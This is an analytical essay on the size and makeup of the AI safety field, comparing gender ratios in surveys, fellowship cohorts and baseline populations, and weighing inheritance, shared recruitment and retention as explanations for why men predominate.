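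A looser definition may explain part of the fivefold rise in non-technical work. The 2025 list includes the European AI Office, with 50 people, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now Institute, with 15 each. All three deal with many effects of AI besides severe risks. The list also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work concerned very advanced AI. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

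Other errors make the total too low. One academic objected that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name. The academic also thought the compiler had missed Chinese research institutes.

The largest gap in the lists is probably the AI companies. The lists give Anthropic and Google DeepMind 40 people each and OpenAI 25. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI focused on safety, around 200 of them at OpenAI. Using her figure instead would raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400. But Mentat complains that nobody defined what she was counting, and the difference between 25 and 200 people at OpenAI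 suggests how much the definition matters.

No later estimate of the whole field seems to exist. There may already be more newcomers than jobs, since AI safety fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and the field would have to triple within a year to employ them all. The most common figures cover trainees, so they include many people who will never work in AI safety.

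### The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

The best evidence on who works in AI safety comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran two surveys in 2024, one for technical alignment researchers and one for effective altruists who did not do that work. It offered to donate $40 to charity for each respondent who was either a grant-funded alignment researcher or an effective altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. About 125 people answered the first survey and 250 the second.

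Some of the 125 respondents may not have been eligible. AE Studio's donations on behalf of alignment respondents correspond to 93 part-time or full-time researchers, about three-quarters of the sample. AE Studio kept all 125 in the analysis and found that stricter inclusion rules made no statistical difference to its main results.

Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment respondents, only a dozen or so of whom were women, and by about two to one among the effective altruists. Most alignment respondents were under 30, so they were born around 1994 or later and were too young to have taken part in the Extropians' early discussions.

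The respondents' politics also differ from the Extropians'. About 55% of alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Libertarians must have made up less than the remaining 42% or so, because that group also included people with a variety of other views, many of whom wrote in their own labels. On the Extropians' list in 2002, 56% were libertarians.

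Alignment researchers were less left-wing than the effective altruists, about 80% of whom were progressive. They also scored higher on "liberty", one of three factors in a questionnaire about moral values. People score highly on it if they resist government control and support a right to personal wealth. Scores in both groups were spread around the middle, but alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it.

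Valuing liberty does not make someone a libertarian. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, which would probably require governments to restrict what companies can do. AE Studio found that a person's liberty score was the best single predictor of their answer to that question, but did not publish whether higher scores went with more or less support. Presumably, people who valued liberty more were less keen on a pause.

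AE Studio's survey may make the field look more like the older communities than it is, because it recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. An engineer who works on language model reliability but has never read either site was unlikely to hear about it. Suppose that 200 of 600 technical researchers read the forums and 90% of those readers are men, while 75% of the other 400 are men. The true share of men is then 80%, but a survey that reaches only the readers will put it at 90%. The survey could also overstate the share of libertarians, because they are more common on LessWrong than in effective altruism.

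There are still some reasons to trust the result. The effective altruists' two-to-one ratio is close to the 68.8% men in that year's EA Survey, though both samples were volunteers from the same movement. The alignment sample was also large for a small field. If there were between 300 and 600 technical researchers in 2024, the survey reached between a fifth and two-fifths of them. Its respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% helped lead an alignment organisation.

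The sample was 90% men, a higher share than among either LessWrong users or effective altruists, the two communities that supplied its recruits, so no mix of typical members of the two could have produced it. Either the survey overstated the share of men, or women in those communities were less likely than men to go into alignment research.

### Applicants and fellows

Training programmes record their applicants, so their figures do not depend on who notices a forum post about a survey. The best-documented programme is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced researchers. In winter 2023–24 there were 4.6 men for every woman among its applicants and four among the scholars it admitted. For the summer 2024 programme the applicant ratio fell to 2.6 to one, which reduced men's share of applicants from 82% to 72% in about half a year.

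The summer 2024 figure is uncertain. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, a May 2026 analysis of applications from several cohorts, leaves out summer 2024 on the grounds that the programme collected no demographic data then. But an earlier comparison of applicants' interests included 719 people of known gender from summer 2024 and the following winter combined. The later analysis counts 517 winter applicants of known gender. If both counts used the same records, MATS knew the gender of only about 200 of the 1,184 people who applied in summer 2024.

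The later figures are more consistent. The table shows the number of men per woman among applicants who gave their gender and among those the mentors judged good enough to take on.

| MATS cohort | Applicants who gave their gender | Men per woman, applicants | Men per woman, passed mentors' bar | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 12 |
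| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 30 |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort, from 24% to 31%. The number of women applying more than tripled, from 126 to 430, while the number of men grew about two and a half times. Successful applicants showed no such trend. Women were 30% of them in the first cohort and 28% in the last, and the numbers are so small that a few decisions could move the share either way.

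Over the four cohorts, mentors passed 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, which suggests that the imbalance among MATS fellows comes mainly from who applies. In 2026 MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with a central process that hid some information about applicants from reviewers. The change had no clear effect on women's success, although data from one cohort would reveal only a large effect.

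A large share of applicants did not state their gender. The gender figures cover about 62% of the 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 reported in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and between 54% and 59% of those in earlier cohorts. If women were more willing than men to answer, the table makes the applicants look more balanced than they were. A steady difference would not create a trend, but a change in who answered could. MATS also recorded applicants' race, but warns that small groups and missing answers make the results hard to interpret.

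The ratios are similar at ARENA, which teaches the programming side of alignment research over five weeks in London. ARENA counted 10 women among 29 participants in January 2026, six among 27 in the previous cohort, and seven among 26 in the May–June cohort. Women were 28% of participants across the three cohorts. The increase in January was probably chance, since replacing two or three women with men would have removed most of it.

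People now entering technical AI safety through MATS and ARENA are about 70% men, close to the share in effective altruism and well below the 90% in the 2024 survey. Their backgrounds are still strongly technical. Both programmes require applicants to show research or engineering ability, and ARENA selects partly on programming skill.

That technical background has changed somewhat. ARENA's January cohort included seven software engineers. The next had only one, though four of its members had worked as software engineers for more than a year. It instead drew academics from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and 12 of its 26 members held or were pursuing doctorates.

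The share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, then fell to 8% in summer 2026. The categories for the summer 2026 cohort add up to only about 75%, so missing answers could account for the drop. The figures are therefore weak evidence for MATS's conclusion that its applicants were becoming slightly less credentialed.

### Whether the change reaches senior posts

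People who enter the field in 2026 will take years to reach positions where they choose projects and hire staff. MATS's mentors are a rough guide to who holds senior positions, because they decide which newcomers to train and in what. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 12 male mentors for every female mentor, three times the ratio among its scholars.

The 12-to-one ratio of men to women depends on one or two people. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* puts the number of mentors at 20, which cannot be split 12 to one. Two women would make the ratio nine to one, and one woman would make it 19 to one. The 12-to-one figure must cover a slightly different group, perhaps 13 mentors with one woman among them. The exact ratio therefore means little, though women were very scarce among the mentors in any case.

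The 2024 survey also gives only limited support for the idea that newcomers include a higher proportion of women. The ratio of men to women seems to have been about five to one among respondents with less than six months' experience, eight to one among those with less than a year, and around nine to one among longer-serving researchers. That is the pattern to expect if recruitment had just begun to change, but the whole sample included only about a dozen women, so no more than a handful of them can have had less than six months' experience.

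The same pattern would appear if women left sooner than men, as may also happen in effective altruism. MATS could check this with its 2025 survey of former fellows, but its published findings don't include the gender of those who stayed in the field. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS (2026) warns that more successful fellows were more likely to answer, so it recommends treating the results as an upper limit on how well alumni do.

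MATS has expanded so much since 2024 that its mentors may now be a very different group. It places about 120 fellows with roughly 100 mentors in each cohort. If all 20 mentors from winter 2023–24 were still there, and the 80 newer ones had the same share of men as recent successful applicants, about 76% of mentors would be men. If the newer mentors resembled the 2024 survey's respondents, the share would be 90%. Publishing the gender split of current mentors would show which estimate is closer.

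The other employers publish even less. None of the AI companies seems to publish the sex, race or nationality of its safety staff, and neither does the UK AI Security Institute or the European AI Office. No survey of the whole field has appeared since AE Studio's. The newest figure on the sex of the field's most influential people is therefore more than two years old and covers a couple of dozen people at most.

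### Technical and governance work

In 2022 technical researchers outnumbered people in governance, policy and advocacy by three to one. By 2025 the lists had about 620 technical workers and 490 others. The number of researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar also grew, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

AE Studio's alignment survey left out governance, so its nine-to-one ratio excludes nearly half the field. Some evidence suggests that governance work attracts more women. Among the 719 MATS applicants from summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 whose gender was known, AI governance was the research interest that leaned most towards women. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts, leaned most towards men.

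This could make a large difference to the share of men in the field. If 90% of 600 technical researchers and 55% of 500 governance workers were men, men would make up 74% of the combined field. The 55% is invented, because nobody seems to have published the real figure. Applying the 90% from AE Studio's survey to all of AI safety assumes that governance is just as male, which the applicants' preferences make doubtful.

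MATS remains a mainly technical route. Applicants can choose more than one track. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 107 of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 had chosen the empirical track, which involves experiments on AI systems. Only 17 had chosen policy and strategy and 20 had chosen technical governance, which covers technical questions that AI rules raise. Offers went to 6.4% of applicants to the empirical track and 3.8% of those to policy and strategy.

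People who work on governance enter the field by other routes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with about 40 staff on the 2025 list, admitted its largest cohort of year-long visitors in 2025. People from its programmes have gone on to work at places including the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, according to its annual report. GovAI intends to do more for people who want careers outside research and policy.

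Governments now also employ AI safety workers. The European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ 85 of the 489 non-technical workers, or 17%, and the UK institute has another 50 people in technical work. Civil-service recruitment reaches people who have never read LessWrong. But some of their staff come through GovAI and similar programmes, so the growth of government jobs does not show that the old recruitment channels have stopped mattering.

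### Where people work and where they come from

Bay Area organisations employ a large part of the AI safety field, but London rivals the Bay Area as a centre. The lists do not give locations, so exact shares cannot be calculated from them. Among the larger entries, Anthropic, METR (which tests what AI systems can do), Goodfire (which studies their internal workings) and OpenAI are based in the Bay Area and have 125 people in total. The UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, GovAI and the Leverhulme Centre have headquarters in England and have 180.

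England's lead depends on the low figure for OpenAI. Replacing the 25 people on the lists with Olson's figure of about 200 would give the four Bay Area organisations about 300. Google DeepMind also has staff in California. The comparison doesn't establish which region has more safety workers, but it shows that neither has nearly all of them.

The training programmes have spread across the same two places. ARENA works from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for researchers. BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs online courses, employs about 20 people, mostly in San Francisco and London. GovAI has opened a London office and plans a bigger presence in Washington, where governance researchers have better access to lawmakers than in Berkeley.

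Five entries on the 2025 lists are clearly Chinese: a research group at Peking University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the China AI Safety and Development Association, Concordia AI and the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence. Together they have 45 people, about 4% of the total. This is almost certainly an undercount, because the compiler's search favoured organisations with English websites and links to the existing field.

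None of the 115 entries is recognisably from India, Africa or Latin America. People from India and Latin America do enter the field, however. ARENA's summer 2026 cohort had participants from India and Argentina, and its January cohort included people from Argentina, Turkey and Russia as well as many from Europe and North America. They all had to travel to London to take part, and ARENA does not report how many came from each country. These regions may also have local groups that are too small, or too little known in English, to appear on the lists.

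The most international body in AI safety is the panel that advises on Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, nominate its members. The panel shows that governments on every continent now take an interest in AI safety, but it is not evidence that paid work in the field is available on every continent, because most members have other jobs.

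No survey of AI safety workers seems to have recorded their first language. MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact all teach in English, and AE Studio recruited on English-language forums. As on LessWrong, "English-speaking" is a better description of the language these people work in than of where they grew up.

### Programmes meant to widen entry

Online courses are the easiest way to widen entry. BlueDot Impact had 400 people on its first AI safety course in 2022, then trained 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, about nine times the number in full-time jobs on the 2025 lists. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants, partly to people changing careers. But it does not seem to publish its students' demographics, so the courses may have reached many more people with the same demographic profile as those already in the field.

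Australia has a smaller but better-documented example. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) was designed for people who cannot leave a job or a family for months to attend an intensive fellowship. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes its first run, in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks, studied on their own during the week and followed a shortened version of ARENA's curriculum. A remote teaching assistant supported both cities.

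TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each finisher had paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165. The programme cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 900 per participant. Free venues helped keep the cost down, as did volunteers doing work that a larger version would have to pay for.

By the time TARA published its results, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three others had found part-time AI safety roles because of their projects. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to work in the field, and one was less motivated. On average, they estimated a 42% chance that they would have finished the same material alone. The results are encouraging for a cheap course, but there was no comparison group, and people who give up 14 Saturdays were probably already motivated.

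TARA's format should suit parents and mid-career people, who are under-represented in a field where most alignment researchers are under 30. Its report shows that technical training can reach people who do not move to London or Berkeley. But it does not give participants' ages or sex, so it does not show whether they differ from the usual recruits in other ways.

ARENA's experience suggests that a programme can attract many more applicants without reaching new groups. It had about 370 applications for January 2026 and 571 for the summer. Both times it advertised in what it called relatively narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, existing AI safety channels and its own mailing list. It did this to attract people who already knew something about AI safety and would be likely to stay in the field. The drawback is that its applicants come largely from existing networks.

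Applicants to MATS who scored well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but over three cohorts MATS found almost no relation between admitted applicants' scores and how well mentors later rated them. It recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. The finding applies only to people who passed selection, so the test could still be screening out applicants who would have struggled.

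References from AI safety organisations, on the other hand, were the kind most strongly associated with selection, and MATS advised showing reviewers which applicants had one. These references were only modestly related to later ratings, and other information in the application accounted for most of that relationship. Applicants from a university or country with no AI safety organisations will find such a reference harder to get, so the advice could help reviewers choose well but also favour applicants who already know people in the field.

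## Inheritance or shared recruitment: why the imbalance lasted

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, almost nine in ten alignment researchers were men. Whether men are overrepresented depends on the comparison group, since they make up 63% of new philosophy doctorates and 89% of first authors at one machine-learning conference.

### The odds ratio

The odds that a member of a group is male are the number of men divided by the number of women. A field that is 90% men has odds of 9, and a baseline that is 80% men has odds of 4. The odds ratio is the field's odds divided by the baseline's, here 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25.

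The odds ratio compares men's and women's chances of moving from the baseline into the field. Suppose the baseline is 8,000 male and 2,000 female programmers, and the field employs 90 of the men and 10 of the women. That is 1.125% of the men and 0.5% of the women, so a man was 2.25 times as likely as a woman to end up in the field. An odds ratio of 1 means that their chances were equal.

Gender differences also compound across the steps of a career. If men are 1.5 times as likely as women to hear about AI safety and, having heard, 1.5 times as likely to take a job in it, they are 2.25 times as likely to end up working in it.

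### What the baselines are

In 2024, 81.4% of US software developers were men, according to Data USA's *Software developers*. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of university computing departments in North America, found that 74.7% of computer science doctoral students whose gender was known were men and 25.0% were women. Women were a slight majority of doctoral students in information science, which many of the same departments teach.

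*Women Earned 37% of U.S. Philosophy Doctorates in 2024* (2025) uses National Science Foundation data to show that women's share of new doctorates stayed near 27% for about 25 years, then began to rise in the late 2010s. Philosophy faculties are older than new graduates and probably more male.

Most figures on the gender of machine-learning authors are old. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that only 10.6% of papers at ICLR 2020 had a woman as first author. *Computer Science Communities* (2021) put women at 10% to 20% of authors in AI and machine learning. The share is somewhat higher at language-processing conferences, where women were first authors of 23.2% of 15,337 papers counted in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026).

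Brazil offers a check from outside the English-speaking world. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers the country's main conference on intelligent systems from 2015 to 2025 and estimates that women were 13.9% of first authors. A language model guessed each author's gender from the given name and could not classify 43 of the 1,066. Nobody has suggested that the Extropians shaped Brazilian computer science, yet the conference's first authors are nearly as male as AE Studio's respondents.

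The table compares alignment researchers, taken as nine men to one woman, with each baseline. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues quote the figure of 22% women for the worldwide AI workforce in their 2025 study of AI workplaces.

| Baseline | Men per woman | Odds ratio for alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| New US philosophy doctorates, 2024 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Computer-science doctoral students, 2025 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
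| First authors, language-processing conferences | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| AI workforce worldwide | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| US software developers, 2024 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| First authors, Brazilian AI conference, 2015–25 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| First authors, ICLR 2020 | 8.4 | 1.1 |

Every ratio is above 1, but the last is so close to 1 that the surplus nearly disappears. But the ICLR figure is four years older than AE Studio's survey, and women's share has probably grown since. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that it was rising by about one percentage point a year across the three main machine-learning conferences. Four more years at that rate would have brought ICLR to 14.6% women, or 5.8 men per woman, and the odds ratio to 1.5.

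AE Studio's figure is also uncertain, because only about a dozen of its respondents were women. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from five to 16 men per woman. The low end is well above the ratio for doctoral students and slightly above that for software developers, but below the estimate for machine-learning authors in 2024. Recruiting on LessWrong and the EA Forum probably also pushed the figure up.

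The baseline share of men can vary widely within a single discipline. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) found that men were 87.25% of authors at FC, a conference on cryptography in finance, and 65.3% at SOUPS, a conference on how people use security and privacy tools. Alignment research covers a similar range of topics, from the mathematics of neural networks to how people rely on chatbots, so a single figure for "computer science" may be the wrong comparison for either end.

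By contrast, people now trying to enter technical AI safety are, if anything, slightly less male than the computer-science doctoral programmes that many of them come from. MATS had 2.1 men for every woman among its summer 2026 applicants, an odds ratio of 0.7 against computer-science doctoral students. The odds ratio for ARENA's recent cohorts is about 0.9.

### What each account predicts

On the inheritance account, the founders' channels kept recruiting people like them. If so, the odds ratio should be clearly above 1, and men should make up a larger share of people who came in through LessWrong than of people with the same training who came in through a university course or a machine learning job.

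If shared recruitment explains the imbalance, the route people took into the field should make no difference to the proportion of men among those with the same training, so the odds ratio should be near 1. The comparison has to account for training because LessWrong could send the field more men simply by having more programmers among its readers than a university reading group has.

On a retention account, men and women would enter in roughly the baseline's proportions, and the surplus of men would appear later because women left sooner.

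### How people came in

No survey of AI safety workers seems to have published both their gender and how they entered the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several surveys of researchers and would-be entrants, but it breaks their answers down by career stage, employer and place of study, not by gender. It does show how much the place where a survey is publicised affects who responds. One survey was announced on LessWrong. In another, an organiser guessed from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

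Effective altruism has better data. The 2024 EA Survey asked people where they first heard of the movement, and its organisers published the percentages for men and women separately. Combining these with the survey's totals of 1,318 men and 504 women gives a rough sex ratio for each route.

| Where people first heard of effective altruism | Men | Women | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten (Scott Alexander's blog) | 9.9% | 3.4% | 7.6 |
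| LessWrong | 7.7% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| GiveWell | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.6 |
| Podcasts | 8.3% | 4.4% | 4.9 |
| 80,000 Hours | 14.3% | 19.5% | 1.9 |
| Local or university group | 7.2% | 11.4% | 1.7 |
| Personal contact | 15.2% | 25.5% | 1.6 |

This prediction of the inheritance account holds. People who arrived through LessWrong or Alexander's blog were far more male than those who arrived through a university group. The ratios for the smaller routes are based on fewer than 25 women each, but the gap is too wide for small samples to explain.

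GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries, did not grow out of transhumanism, yet its recruits are as male as LessWrong's. Podcast recruits are almost as male. How a route works may matter more than where it came from, since people find and follow all four of the most male routes alone, mostly online, while two of the three least male routes involve meeting somebody. The survey data cannot separate these two explanations, and the published results do not break down the routes by occupation.

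Earlier surveys show the same pattern. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that personal contacts and 80,000 Hours seemed to recruit more women. In *EA Survey 2022*, 30.2% of women, non-binary people and those who described their gender in their own words had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, against 18.4% of men. These results don't fit well with the idea that networks of friends keep a community narrow, since friends have brought a more even gender mix into effective altruism than websites have. Some of these women may be partners of men who were already members, as Chris Rasch suspected of the women at Extropian conferences. But partners are counted as family, and family members of all kinds made up only 16.9% of the contacts people described.

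LessWrong can account for little of the movement's gender imbalance today. Leaving out everyone who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong or Alexander's blog would lower men's share of the men and women in the 2024 survey from 72% to 70%.

The effect was larger in 2014, when 39.1% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. If those people had the same sex ratio as LessWrong's recruits in 2024, and everyone else had the same ratio as the other recruits in 2024, men would have been about 77% of the men and women who answered in 2014. The actual figure was 77%. By 2019, LessWrong's share had dropped to 9.6% and men's share had stopped falling. The estimate is crude, so the close match is probably partly luck, and the early survey may have reached a disproportionate number of LessWrong readers. Still, the match suggests that a channel the first group built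 made effective altruism about five points more male, and that the effect faded as other channels grew.

LessWrong's own recruitment has changed much less. Of the 260 people who answered in the 2024 census, 21.9% had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, which was the largest source. Another 17.3% had come through links from Alexander's blogs, and 7.7% had been around since Overcoming Bias. Among the 42 who had joined within the past year, the two largest sources were again Alexander's blogs and the Harry Potter story, although Yudkowsky had finished it about ten years earlier. Only two of the 42 came through a friend.

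LessWrong is about as clear a founder effect as the data could show, since its founders' own writing still brings in many of its readers. A founder effect is also consistent with the forum's sex ratio, which is about seven men for every woman among census respondents, counted by gender identity. The odds of a respondent being a man are 1.6 times the odds among software developers, and more than four in ten respondents work or study outside computing. Shared recruitment from computing therefore cannot by itself explain the imbalance at LessWrong, though it may explain the imbalance in newer parts of the AI safety field.

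The census organisers did not publish referrals by gender, so nobody can say whether the Harry Potter story brought in more men than the other routes did. Not all LessWrong readers became alignment researchers, so the inheritance account needs evidence about those who did. The only such evidence comes from the forum-recruited respondents to AE Studio's survey.

### Why worry about AI does not explain who joined

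In public opinion surveys, women tend to report more worry about AI than men do. If worry led people into AI safety, the field should be less male than its baseline.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in computing, 800 are men, and 40% of the men and 50% of the women are worried about AI. The worried group has 320 men and 100 women, so it is 76% men rather than 80%, and its odds ratio against the baseline is 0.8. If the field that forms out of this group has an odds ratio of 2 against the same baseline, some step after people become worried must favour men by a factor of 2.5 in the odds.

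General worry about AI clearly does not separate those who joined the field from those who did not. Someone who fears for her job, her privacy or her children's schooling may answer a pollster as strongly as someone who expects human extinction, but AI safety recruits mainly from people with the second fear. People in computing may also differ from the general public. Before joining, a person has to learn that the field exists, think that it deals with what worries her, and believe that someone like her could do the work.

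Many people fail at the first of those steps. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers for a study summarised in the *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. The interviews took place around 2022, before ChatGPT made the subject far better known. When most AI researchers had never heard of alignment, the few places where people discussed it strongly influenced who could take it up, and the most prominent was a forum with at least seven men for every woman. Awareness has since spread through newspapers and university courses, which could explain why recent applicants are so much less male than the researchers of 2024.

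### Who leaves

For differences in retention alone to produce the field's surplus of men, men would have to be three times as likely as women to stay. A group with the sex ratio of computer-science doctoral students, three men for every woman, would reach nine to one if 75% of the men and 25% of the women remained. A smaller difference could still account for part of the surplus. If 80% of men and 60% of women stayed, the ratio would rise from 3.0 to 4.0.

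In 2023, two magazine articles described reasons women might leave. In February, Time published accounts from women who said men in effective altruism had sexually harassed, pressured or assaulted them. Several said it was hard to refuse or complain because the movement mixed work, housing, friendship and dating. In March, Bloomberg Businessweek published similar accounts from women around the rationalist community in the Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers lived.

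The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that it took such reports seriously and had already acted on some of the cases. Some rationalists said that their community had excluded several of the men before the reports. Other members argued that individual accounts, however serious, could not show that harassment was more common in these circles than in universities, technology companies or other close-knit groups.

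That last objection is right, but the accounts do not have to establish a high rate of harassment to show that some women had a strong reason to leave. They cannot show how many left, or whether enough left to change the sex ratio. The baseline already includes the effects of harassment in computing generally, so harassment would raise the odds ratio only if it drove more women out of AI safety than out of other jobs in AI.

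The closest thing to a comparison is *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, a study of AI workplaces in general. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) collected 796 complete survey responses from AI professionals and doctoral students between November 2023 and March 2024. They advertised the survey at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and through groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI.

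Almost two-thirds of respondents (65.7%) had never considered leaving their employer for reasons to do with diversity and inclusion, while 152 (19.1%) had considered it at least several times a year. Women and people of other minority genders made up 77% of those 152, against 70% of all respondents. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 17, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was much clearer for microaggressions, which are small slights based on group membership. Women and people of other minority genders made up 313 of the 384 respondents who reported them (82%). Disabled respondents were significantly more likely than others to have thought of leaving.

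Women were 60.55% of the sample, almost three times their share of the AI workforce. Abdulsalam and colleagues warned that the groups they recruited through were likely to attract people who cared about the subject, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all AI workers. The question was also about leaving an employer, which can mean moving to another AI company rather than leaving the field. Sixty-seven respondents worked at Google DeepMind, which employs many safety researchers. Their answers were slightly more favourable than other respondents', but the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper does not separate DeepMind's safety staff from its other employees.

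Philosophy may be an example of better retention. Women's share of philosophy degrees began to rise at about the same time at the bachelor's and doctoral levels. If the cause had been more women choosing philosophy as undergraduates, the rise in doctorates should have come about seven years later. *Women Earned 37% of U.S. Philosophy Doctorates in 2024* suggests that women at both levels may have become less likely to drop out, perhaps because departments became more welcoming, but gives this explanation well under a 50% chance of being adequate. Similarly, if women's share of senior AI safety researchers rose in the same years as their share of applicants, better retention would be a likelier cause than new recruitment.

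### Cost, visas and English

The cost of living in the Bay Area, immigration rules and the use of English also limit who can join. They explain the field's location and language better than they explain its sex ratio.

Visas are the easiest of the three to test. More than half of the computer-science doctoral students in the Computing Research Association's survey were not US residents. These students included 3.1 men for every woman, compared with 2.7 among residents. If immigration rules kept every foreign student out of AI safety jobs in the United States, the remaining pool would be slightly less male but much more American. The association also named visa and immigration problems as one likely reason for the steep fall in computer-science master's enrolment in 2025, so this filter may be getting stricter.

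Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts AI publications in English, and in 2024 China accounted for 17.8% of them, against 7.3% for the United States. Chinese organisations have about 4% of the people on the 2025 lists of AI safety workers. Even allowing for the lists' bias towards English-speaking organisations, many Chinese researchers can write a paper in English but are not part of the networks that hire for AI safety. Reading an English-language forum every day and joining in its arguments and jokes takes a different kind of fluency from writing a technical paper.

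The baseline also varies by country. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that women make up 29.6% of AI authors and inventors in Canada, 30.1% in Australia and 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and that no country is close to parity. A field that hired evenly across those three countries would be about 70% men, which is close to the current share among MATS and ARENA applicants and participants.

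The cost of living in Berkeley probably has some effect on the field's sex ratio, but nobody seems to have measured it. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 83% of respondents had no children. If women with young children find it harder to move than men do, the field would lose more mothers than fathers by being based in an expensive city. That would raise the share of men even if the field had inherited no imbalance from the transhumanists, although they helped choose Berkeley.

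### A study that would separate the accounts

The most useful study would be a survey of everyone who applies to the main training programmes, covering their gender, their previous field of study or work, and where they first came across AI safety. Researchers could then compare people with the same training who arrived by different routes, such as computer-science doctoral students who found the field through LessWrong and those who heard of it from a supervisor.

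A study needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% men and 75% men at the usual significance level. This is feasible, since MATS had 1,373 applicants of known gender for summer 2026 alone and its application form would need only one or two more questions.

Following the same people for five years would test retention. The researchers would have to find those who left and ask why, because a survey of current workers would miss them. The study would also need a comparison group from a neighbouring field, such as computer security or AI ethics, to tell whether women were leaving AI safety in particular or technical work in general.

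The study would provide little evidence about people who joined before about 2022, when the field was a third of its present size and LessWrong mattered more. The best remaining evidence about them is the archives and their own recollections of how they joined. MATS and a few similar programmes kept records of their early applicants, and some organisers may still have the emails.

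## Whether the field's makeup produced blind spots

Critics care about the field's makeup because they think a narrow membership skewed its priorities (their fourth premise) and a more varied one would have chosen better (their fifth). A blind spot here is something a group overlooks because of who its members are. A group that examines a danger and ranks it low may be mistaken, but it has not overlooked the danger. To show a blind spot, a critic has to identify something the field overlooked, connect it to the members' backgrounds, and explain why overlooking it was an error.

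### Present harms to minorities

Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that affluent white men were worrying about superintelligence while ordinary software harmed other people. The title of a later EA Forum discussion, *This demographic [white, male, and tech-focused] has historically been disconnected*, similarly criticizes the group's distance from social impact.

AI safety researchers do little work on biased software, but that is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the field exists to reduce severe risks and researchers in AI ethics study the harms Crawford described. Evidence about attitudes is more useful. When AE Studio asked effective altruists to rate causes, they rated global health, animal welfare and research into which causes to support above AI risk. AI risk averaged 3.84 on a five-point scale, lower than the 4.43 respondents had predicted the community would give it. Only about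 a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

A mostly white and male movement rated the health of people in poor countries above AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a group with this makeup cannot see present suffering outside itself. AE Studio observed that funding matches the predictions more closely than the ratings. To that extent, the complaint about priorities applies more to a few large funders than to the members.

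Alignment researchers scored lower than the effective altruists on compassion, a factor that includes care for the vulnerable, though both groups scored high. This may be because people who care most about present suffering choose other work.

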